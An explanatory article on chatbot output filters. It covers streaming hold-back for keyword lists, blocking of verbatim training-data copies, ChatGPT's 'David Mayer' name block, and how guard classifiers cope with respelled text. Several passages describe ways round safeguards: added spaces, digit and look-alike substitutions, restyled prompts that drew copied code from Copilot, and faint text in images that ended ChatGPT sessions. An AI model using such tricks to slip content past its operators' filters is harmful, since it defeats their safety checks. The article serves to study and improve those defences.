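At each point, the filter holds back the longest ending of the text that is also the beginning of the entry. This is at most seven characters, because the eighth completes the match. For an entry of *n* characters, the filter holds back at most *n* − 1, which is 99 for the longest entry that Bedrock accepts (100 characters).

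Whole-word matching requires holding back slightly more text, because "car park" may turn out to be the start of "car parks". The filter therefore holds all eight characters until the next one arrives. Under Unicode's default rules, the number rises to nine, because a period doesn't always end a word.

Now suppose the filter searches for substrings again but allows any number of dividers between "car" and "park". After "car" and *m* dividers, "park" may still follow, so the filter may have to hold *m* + 6 characters while it waits to see whether the final "k" arrives. No fixed limit is enough, because under a limit of *H* characters, a reply with "car" followed by *H* dividers would push "car" onto the screen while a match was still possible.

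The operator can solve this by having the filter ignore at most *c* dividers in a row, which limits the hold-back to *c* + 6 characters. A filter that ignores dividers between all the letters needs to hold back up to 6*c* + 6 characters, because "carpark" has six gaps, each with up to *c* dividers.

| Longest run of dividers ignored | Hold-back, dividers only between the words | Hold-back, dividers between any letters |
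|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 24 |
| 10 | 16 | 66 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit |

A cap of three has little downside. The filter would miss "car" and "park" with a line of 40 hyphens between them, but a reader wouldn't take those for "car park" anyway. Drupal's *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* has a cap for a similar reason. It holds back everything between a start marker and a stop marker, but if the buffer passes 8,192 bytes before the stop marker arrives, it evaluates the text immediately to limit memory use.

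### Checking before or after display

F5, a security company, collects the whole reply before scanning it. This avoids splitting phrases between scans, but the user has to wait for the entire reply.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two other options. By default, Bedrock holds one or more pieces of the response until it has checked them. In asynchronous mode, it displays each piece immediately, checks it in the background, and blocks later pieces if it finds a violation. Bedrock can't mask sensitive information in this mode.

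Azure has the same two options. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees that the delayed warning will come within about 1,000 characters of the violation, enough text for the user to read a paragraph first. Microsoft recommends the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous one for uses such as internal programming tools. It also tells developers to be ready to remove text the user has already seen.

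According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, NeMo Guardrails by default checks 200 tokens at a time and carries 50 over to the next check. Any phrase of up to 51 tokens therefore appears whole in at least one check, even if it crosses a boundary. But unless the operator changes the setting, the software displays tokens before checking them, so the overlap helps it detect a phrase but doesn't keep the phrase off the screen.

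Waiting for more text helps a classifier more than a keyword list, because a single token rarely shows whether a reply is harmful. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that checks the reply at the end of each sentence while the model writes the next one. The user sees a sentence only after it passes. The classifier caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. A keyword filter can decide after a few characters, so an operator who uses only a list has little reason to display text before checking it.

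### Blocking word-for-word copies

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which may include private or copyrighted text. The obvious defense is to compare the reply with the training data and block exact copies. In 2022 GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had an optional filter that hid suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code.

GitHub hadn't published its filter's exact method, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a stricter filter, MemFree, for *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Before the model writes a token, MemFree checks whether it would complete a run of ten tokens from the training data. If so, the model has to choose another token. MemFree doesn't need to hold back output for checking, because it blocks the tenth token before the model writes it.

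The training data took up about 800 gigabytes, so the researchers stored the ten-token runs in a Bloom filter, a compact row of bits that all start at 0. To add a run, the program calculates seven positions from it and sets the bits there to 1. To look up a run, it calculates the positions in the same way and checks whether all seven bits are 1. A stored run always passes this test. A new run occasionally passes too, if other runs happen to have set the same bits. For *N* runs and a false-match rate *f*, the filter needs

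−*N* ln *f* / (ln 2)² bits.

At the researchers' rate of 1%, each run takes about 9.6 bits, however long its text is. They saved more space by storing only runs that occurred at least ten times, and the result took up 1.6 gigabytes.

Researchers tested the MemFree filter on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, with 30,000 passages from the training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and compared its continuation with the original. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 continuations exactly without the filter and four with it. All four came from passages too rare to be in the filter.

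That is almost perfect by the standard of exact match, but the model still produced text that a person would consider copied, with a misspelling, different punctuation or spacing, or "&" in place of "and". The researchers also counted near-copies in GPT-Neo's unfiltered output, using a score for shared word sequences. In the worst case, they found twice as many copies with this score as with exact comparison, so a filter for exact copies would have missed half. They caution that the score can overcount or undercount copies.

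Copilot's filter had similar gaps. Copilot sometimes suggested code that differed from public code only in capitals, spacing or small errors, although nobody had asked for changes. When the researchers wrote the prompt in another style, for instance with French variable names, Copilot continued in that style and reproduced the rest of a well-known function.

They also gave two versions of GPT-3 the first 100 words of well-known texts in four formats. The table shows how many prompts led to a close copy of the next 50 words.

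| Texts | GPT-3 version | As published | Lowercase | Double spaces | All capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 software licenses | Original | 23 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| 42 software licenses | Second | 30 | 25 | 25 | 13 |
| 100 famous speeches | Original | 20 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 famous speeches | Second | 12 | 11 | 6 | 3 |

The model's continuations followed the format of the prompt, so an exact comparison with the published text would miss most of the copies in the last three columns. A comparison that ignored case and spaces, such as collation at strength 1 with the shifted treatment, would find these copies despite all three changes. No collation setting would match French variable names to English ones.

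MemFree also interfered with harmless text. Ippolito and colleagues found that 86.8% of the reference summaries in a standard test on scientific papers contained at least one run that the filter would have prevented. Much of this may be chance. A 150-token summary has 141 runs, so a false-match rate of 1% gives it about a 76% chance of at least one accidental match. In one Russian test, 42.9% of all runs matched. GPT-Neo's vocabulary comes from English and breaks other languages into many small tokens, so ten tokens of Russian may be only a few common words. These errors do less harm than a blocked message, since the model can continue with a different word.

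Ippolito and colleagues concluded that filters for exact copies are necessary but not sufficient. The models they tested are very old, but newer work supports the conclusion. *SCOPE* (2025) describes MemFree as effective against exact repeats but vulnerable to paraphrases and minor edits, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes a similar point about copyrighted works.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely a model is to produce a copy, instead of checking a single reply. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14.3% chance of continuing with the exact text. Two near-copies had chances of 14.8% and 6.7%, so blocking only the exact text would leave most of the risk.

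The researchers also tested a larger model, OLMo 2 32B, on passages from Wikipedia. They counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one in 1,000 chance of copying it. By that standard, 1.42% of passages were extractable when only exact copies counted, and 2.57% when near-copies counted too. An exact comparison therefore missed about 45% of the extractable passages, close to the worst case of 2022.

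Defenses that don't compare strings also have drawbacks. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to memorize five classic novels and then tried three ways to stop it from reciting them. Without a defense, the model copied 26.3% of the reference text on average.

| Defense | Text copied | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the model away from words that a second model, trained on the novels, predicts | 19–20% | Copying remains common |
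| Train the model to prefer refusing | 0.2% | 58% of answers to factual questions get stuck in repetition |
| Refuse when a classifier detects signs of copying inside the model | 2.9% | The model refuses 84% of requests to describe events in the novels |

In a second model, the repetition affected only 10–14% of answers.

### The David Mayer case

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT couldn't answer the question "Who is David Mayer?" The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that the chatbot stopped partway through its reply, deleted what it had written and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the same thing happened with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, and that the error ended the chat.

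The filter evidently checked replies. According to 404 Media, the error occurred even when a user typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left, so that only the reply would contain the name. The deleted text also suggests that ChatGPT displayed its replies before the filter had finished checking them. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that OpenAI's service for programmers didn't have this problem, so the block was probably in the ChatGPT application, not the model.

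OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and it fixed the error. It didn't explain why Zittrain, Turley and three other people were on the list. Ars Technica suspects the filter began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison for bribery, when he was actually the whistleblower in the case. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, who told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him.

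A name filter of this kind also affects everyone who shares the name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that one user set their name to David Mayer in ChatGPT, which then refused to acknowledge it. Others could also exploit the filter. An engineer showed that putting the name in faint lettering inside an image was enough to interrupt a session, and the user might not know why.

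No comparison rule could distinguish the pupil from the person on the list. A filter can also miss the intended person when the text uses another form of the name. Some people guessed that the block concerned David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild" normally. He said he hadn't asked for any removal.

An operator could narrow the rule by requiring a second term near the name, such as "bribery" near "Brian Hood". That would spare most namesakes but would still block true accounts of how Hood exposed the bribery. After OpenAI removed the block on David Mayer, ChatGPT replied that the name was "relatively common" and asked which person the user meant, according to Entrepreneur. The other five names still produced errors.

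## Whether trained classifiers have the same gaps

A trained classifier scores the whole text, so in principle it can use the rest of a sentence to tell one David Mayer from another, which a keyword list can't do. But its design doesn't guarantee that it will treat "carpark" and "car park" alike without a written rule.

### How a classifier receives text

A classifier calculates its score from lists of numbers called vectors, instead of comparing strings. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Each number selects a vector, whose values are learned during training.

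In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain that most tokenisers give common words a single token and split rarer ones. "Dogs" may be one token or two ("dog" and "s"). A tokeniser built from web pages full of the typo "teh" may have a token for it, while one built from edited text would probably split it. GPT-4's tokeniser splits digits into groups of three, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7".

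The table shows how a tokeniser might treat four forms of one harmless word. The splits and numbers are invented, since every tokeniser has its own.

| Text | Tokens | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| carpark | "car", "park" | 310, 874 |
| car park | "car", " park" | 310, 2951 |
| CARPARK | "CAR", "PARK" | 6120, 9043 |
| carpark with a Cyrillic "с" | "с", "ar", "park" | 1467, 283, 874 |

A reader sees one word, but the first and third rows have no number in common. Before training, the vectors for "park" and " park" are as unrelated as those for "park" and "Tuesday". They become similar only because the training text uses them in similar ways. Both are very common, so the model has many examples to learn from, but "carpark" with a Cyrillic letter may never appear in the training text.

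Folding text before classifying it guarantees that strings with the same folded form get the same score. If *k* is the folding and *g* is the classifier's score, then *k*(*s*) = *k*(*t*) implies *g*(*k*(*s*)) = *g*(*k*(*t*)). Without folding, the scores of two variants can differ by any amount, and training makes them similar only for variants like those in its examples. Some classifiers include a little folding. The "uncased" version of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, converts text to lowercase first, so "CARPARK" and "carpark" become the same input.

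Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers, to measure how much the tokeniser matters. They asked each model easy questions in five languages, with typos, look-alike letters and other changes. The changes reduced performance more in the other languages than in English, and every model had trouble with decorative Unicode characters. A tokeniser that splits text into bytes, with a vocabulary of 259, was more robust than the standard kinds, some of which have vocabularies of over 250,000.

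Odd spelling usually produces more and shorter tokens, so a filter can look for text with few characters per token. *Broken-Token* (2025) compared ordinary prompts with copies written with digits in place of letters, and found a difference in characters per token far too large to be chance with both tokenisers it tested. But the measure doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it could also flag ordinary text in a language that the tokeniser covers badly.

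### HateCheck

Researchers used to judge hate speech classifiers mainly by a single score on a large collection of posts, which doesn't show what kinds of text the classifiers get wrong. In *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues instead wrote 29 small tests, each for one kind of text. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organizations that deal with online hate. The final set has 3,728 short texts, and at least four of five annotators agreed with the label on each.

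The tests covered two versions of BERT trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective (from Google's Jigsaw unit) and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of hateful texts each flagged.

| Hateful texts | BERT, collection 1 | BERT, collection 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, including those below | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Neighboring letters swapped | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
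| Letters missing | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Space between words missing | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Spaces added between letters | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Digits used as letters | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |

SiftNinja flagged so few texts of any kind that its row-by-row scores can't be used to judge the effect of spelling. The other three did worse on every kind of altered spelling than on hateful texts overall, though Perspective did only slightly worse on swapped letters. So they had the same gaps as a keyword list, but less severe ones, since a classifier that doesn't recognize a word can still use the rest of the sentence.

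The classifiers also tended to block harmless text, as the list did. Perspective correctly passed only 15.6% of texts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on simple keyword rules. All these results date from December 2020 and January 2021, and mainly show how to run such a test.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages. It adapted the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin because they don't use the Latin alphabet.

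### Newer tests

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. They examined 1,086 hateful texts that the services had missed and recorded the likely reason for each. Unusual spelling accounted for 0–3% of the misses, depending on the service. Implicit hate, which insults a group without slurs or other obvious words, accounted for 19–28%.

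The small share of misses involving respelled words doesn't show that services rarely miss such words. If the test collections contained few of them, a service could miss every one and the share would still be near zero. One of the two collections behind this analysis was partly written by a language model, which would normally spell correctly. The result for implicit hate is firmer. Perspective missed 20.9% of the hateful texts in a collection of explicit comments and 75.4% in a collection of mostly implicit ones. A normaliser can't help with implicit hate, because there is no forbidden word to restore.

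A direct test of spelling has to compare a classifier's results on the same texts before and after their spelling is changed. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) notes that safety benchmarks have traditionally focused less on whether a verdict stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a classifier for Singapore, is one exception. It made five copies of each text in a test set in Singlish, Singapore's everyday English, and added random changes of case, punctuation and spelling. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were harmful.

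| Classifier | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 87.1 | 85.6 |
| LionGuard 1 | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 64.0 | 52.2 |

OpenAI's service lost almost 12 points and LionGuard 2 hardly any, so a trained classifier doesn't have to be fragile. The older LionGuard's score unexpectedly rose, perhaps because the changes made it flag more texts of every kind, but we can't tell from the scores alone. The test also mixed several kinds of change, so it doesn't show which ones lowered the scores.

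Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested the changes separately on a Polish guard model, a classifier built to screen messages to and from a chatbot. They used 520 harmful requests. The model gives a yes-or-no verdict in each of five categories, such as crime and self-harm, for a total of 2,600 verdicts. The table shows how many verdicts changed when the spelling did, with and without a normaliser in front of the model.

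| Change to the requests | Verdicts changed | With the normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits used as letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces added between letters | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Letters repeated | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Polish accents removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several changes together | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The normaliser reversed every look-alike substitution, so the model received the original text and gave the original verdicts. It was designed not to restore missing accents, because that involves guesswork and the model already performed well without them. Normalising text also helped detectors of AI-written text in the 2026 studies, so it seems worth doing before a classifier as well as before a keyword list.

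These figures probably overstate real-world performance. The researchers wrote the normaliser to reverse changes they had made themselves, and three of the six kinds had also appeared in the model's training data. Real users will think of other changes. Since every request was harmful, the test can't show whether the normaliser would cause harmless requests to be blocked.

On a Polish version of HateCheck, the same model correctly classified only 41% of the hateful texts with added spaces. The two BERT models of 2020 scored 43.9% and 37.6% in English. The comparison is rough because the languages and texts differ, but it doesn't suggest that small classifiers no longer have this problem.

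Górski and colleagues also built a much simpler classifier that only counts words and short runs of letters. On text similar to the training data, its F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.868 out of a maximum of 1, against 0.911 for the guard model. On the 520 harmful requests, it scored 0.462 against 0.496. Much of what a small guard model does could therefore be done by a long list of words with a weight for each. Counting runs of letters also allows for some differences in spelling. "Carpark" and "car park" share the runs "car", "par" and "ark", so the program treats them as similar, though not as equal.

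Published scores on altered text may be unreliable because the model may have trained on the test texts. *PL-Guard* (2025) provides 900 Polish texts for testing guard models and a second copy with 1 to 20 random errors in each text. Górski and colleagues' model scored 0.997 at detecting unsafe text in this set, and its score did not drop on the altered copy. They then found that their training data contained 899 of the 900 original texts and 765 of the altered ones, so they discarded the result.

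### What the chatbot can read

A variant that a filter misses matters only if the model understands it in a prompt or the user understands it in a reply.

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave language models school mathematics problems in which every character was a separate token. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

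| Model | Normal tokens | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 |

The larger models did almost as well without whole words, but had more trouble when an invisible character was added after every visible one. DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, while that of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. When told to remove the stray characters first, the Qwen3 model recovered to 72.8%. It wrote out whole words rather than going letter by letter, which suggests that it had already recognized them.

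This matters for filters because a guard model has to check every message, so operators prefer a small one that is cheap to run. Górski and colleagues' model has 124 million parameters. If reading damaged text depends on model size, a chatbot may understand a message that its guard model can't. I think this is likely at most, because solving a mathematics problem takes more than recognizing words, and Altıntaş and colleagues found that the tokeniser mattered more than size in their models.

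Earlier studies have mixed results. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites tests in which GPT-4 handled misspellings nearly as well as people. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which errors as small as "libarary" for "library" made large and small models noticeably less accurate. These results are compatible, since a model may recognize a misspelled word and still do worse on the question. The models in all these studies are at least a year old, and current ones probably read damaged text better.

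Even recent models can miss character substitutions. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots. Replacing letters with look-alikes didn't work at first, because ChatGPT and Gemini answered correctly even when the text was hard for a person to read. But both models failed to recognize some look-alike digits. When the researchers changed the 8-gallon jug in a textbook puzzle to 6 gallons, using a character that looks like a 6, Gemini solved the familiar 8-gallon version.

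The researchers found a version of each of 69 questions that the models answered incorrectly, and needed fewer than two attempts per question on average. They chose characters that the models had already failed to identify and kept trying until an answer was wrong, so the result doesn't estimate how often models misread ordinary text.

The difference between letters and digits makes sense, because a model can use context to restore a damaged word but often not a damaged number. Only one letter fits the gap in "We left the car in the c_r park", while any of ten digits fits the gap in "The door code is 17_6". So if a filter misses "1776" in a prompt because of a look-alike digit, the chatbot may well misread the number too, and the miss then does little harm. In a reply, the same miss does its full harm because a person reads the look-alike as a 7.

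The respellings people can read also depend on their language. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) describes how the Korean script allows respellings, based on sound or shape, that native speakers read easily. An operator who tests only English variants would not learn whether a classifier catches these.

### Languages and slang

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models as hate speech classifiers in eight Southeast Asian languages. OpenAI's o3 had the highest F1 score in every language, from 80 in Thai to 89 in Indonesian. The scores of smaller models varied much more between languages. Pangea, for example, scored 74 in Vietnamese but 54 in Tagalog, which its developers had left out of its multilingual training. The tests that depended on slang were the hardest.

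After Ng and colleagues further trained nine of the models on labeled posts, seven improved in Singlish and seven got worse in Mandarin. Gemma's score rose from 74 to 86 in Singlish and fell from 77 to 65 in Mandarin. The researchers suspect that the training posts contained too few of the altered spellings in the Mandarin tests, such as words in Latin letters. By contrast, adding a folding rule for one language needn't change how a filter treats another.

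The researchers didn't test messages that mix languages, which they describe as common in the region.

Slang also changes. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes people coining new terms when platforms start to catch the old ones. An operator can add a new word to a list within minutes of hearing it. A classifier may infer the word's meaning from context, but someone has to collect and label examples before it can learn the word properly.

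### Using both

Microsoft says its default classifiers are "sufficient for most content moderation needs" and offers blocklists for customer-specific terms. This division of work seems reasonable for ordinary harmful content in well-covered languages. The classifier can recognize a threat that uses no listed word, and the blocklist can cover code names such as "Athena". One request to Microsoft's service can return both the classifier and blocklist results.

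Besides having uneven coverage, a classifier used alone can raise many false alarms. Górski and colleagues cite a comparison of guard models on real Polish chatbot traffic, where only a few percent of messages were harmful. Only 11.4% of Qwen3Guard's alerts were correct, compared with 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 77.7% for Bielik Guard, whose own developers ran the comparison.

How much a second filter adds depends on whether the two miss the same messages. Suppose the operator blocks a message if either filter flags it. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of forbidden messages that the list and the classifier miss, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ their false-block rates. The combined rates *m* and *f* then satisfy

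max(0, *m*₁ + *m*₂ − 1) ≤ *m* ≤ min(*m*₁, *m*₂),

max(*f*₁, *f*₂) ≤ *f* ≤ min(1, *f*₁ + *f*₂).

If a keyword list misses 40% of the messages it should catch and a classifier misses 10%, the two together miss between 0% and 10%. They would miss 4% if their misses were independent. The figure is likely to be higher for unusual spellings, because a change that breaks an exact match also gives the classifier unfamiliar tokens. Putting one normaliser in front of both filters reduces these shared misses, while a second filter that receives the same altered spellings may add little.

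The list adds few false blocks if its entries are distinctive. With false-block rates of 0.02% for the list and 0.5% for the classifier, the combined rate is at most 0.52%.

For an ambiguous list entry such as "charge" or "bypass", the operator can require both the keyword list and the classifier to flag a message. The classifier then determines whether a matching message is harmless, such as one about a phone battery or heart surgery. This rule misses any message that either filter misses, so it is a poor choice for a secret product name, which the classifier is unlikely to flag.
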